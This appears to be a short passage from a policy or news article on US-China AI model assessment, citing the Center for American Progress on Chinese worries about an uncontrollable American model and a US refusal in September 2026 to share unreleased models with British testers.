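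Chinese models are easier to assess because anyone can already examine them. The Center for American Progress thinks that China's leaders worry more about an American company rushing out a model that nobody can control. To reassure them, the US would have to share some information about its unreleased models with Chinese testers, but in September 2026 it refused to show those models even to the British.
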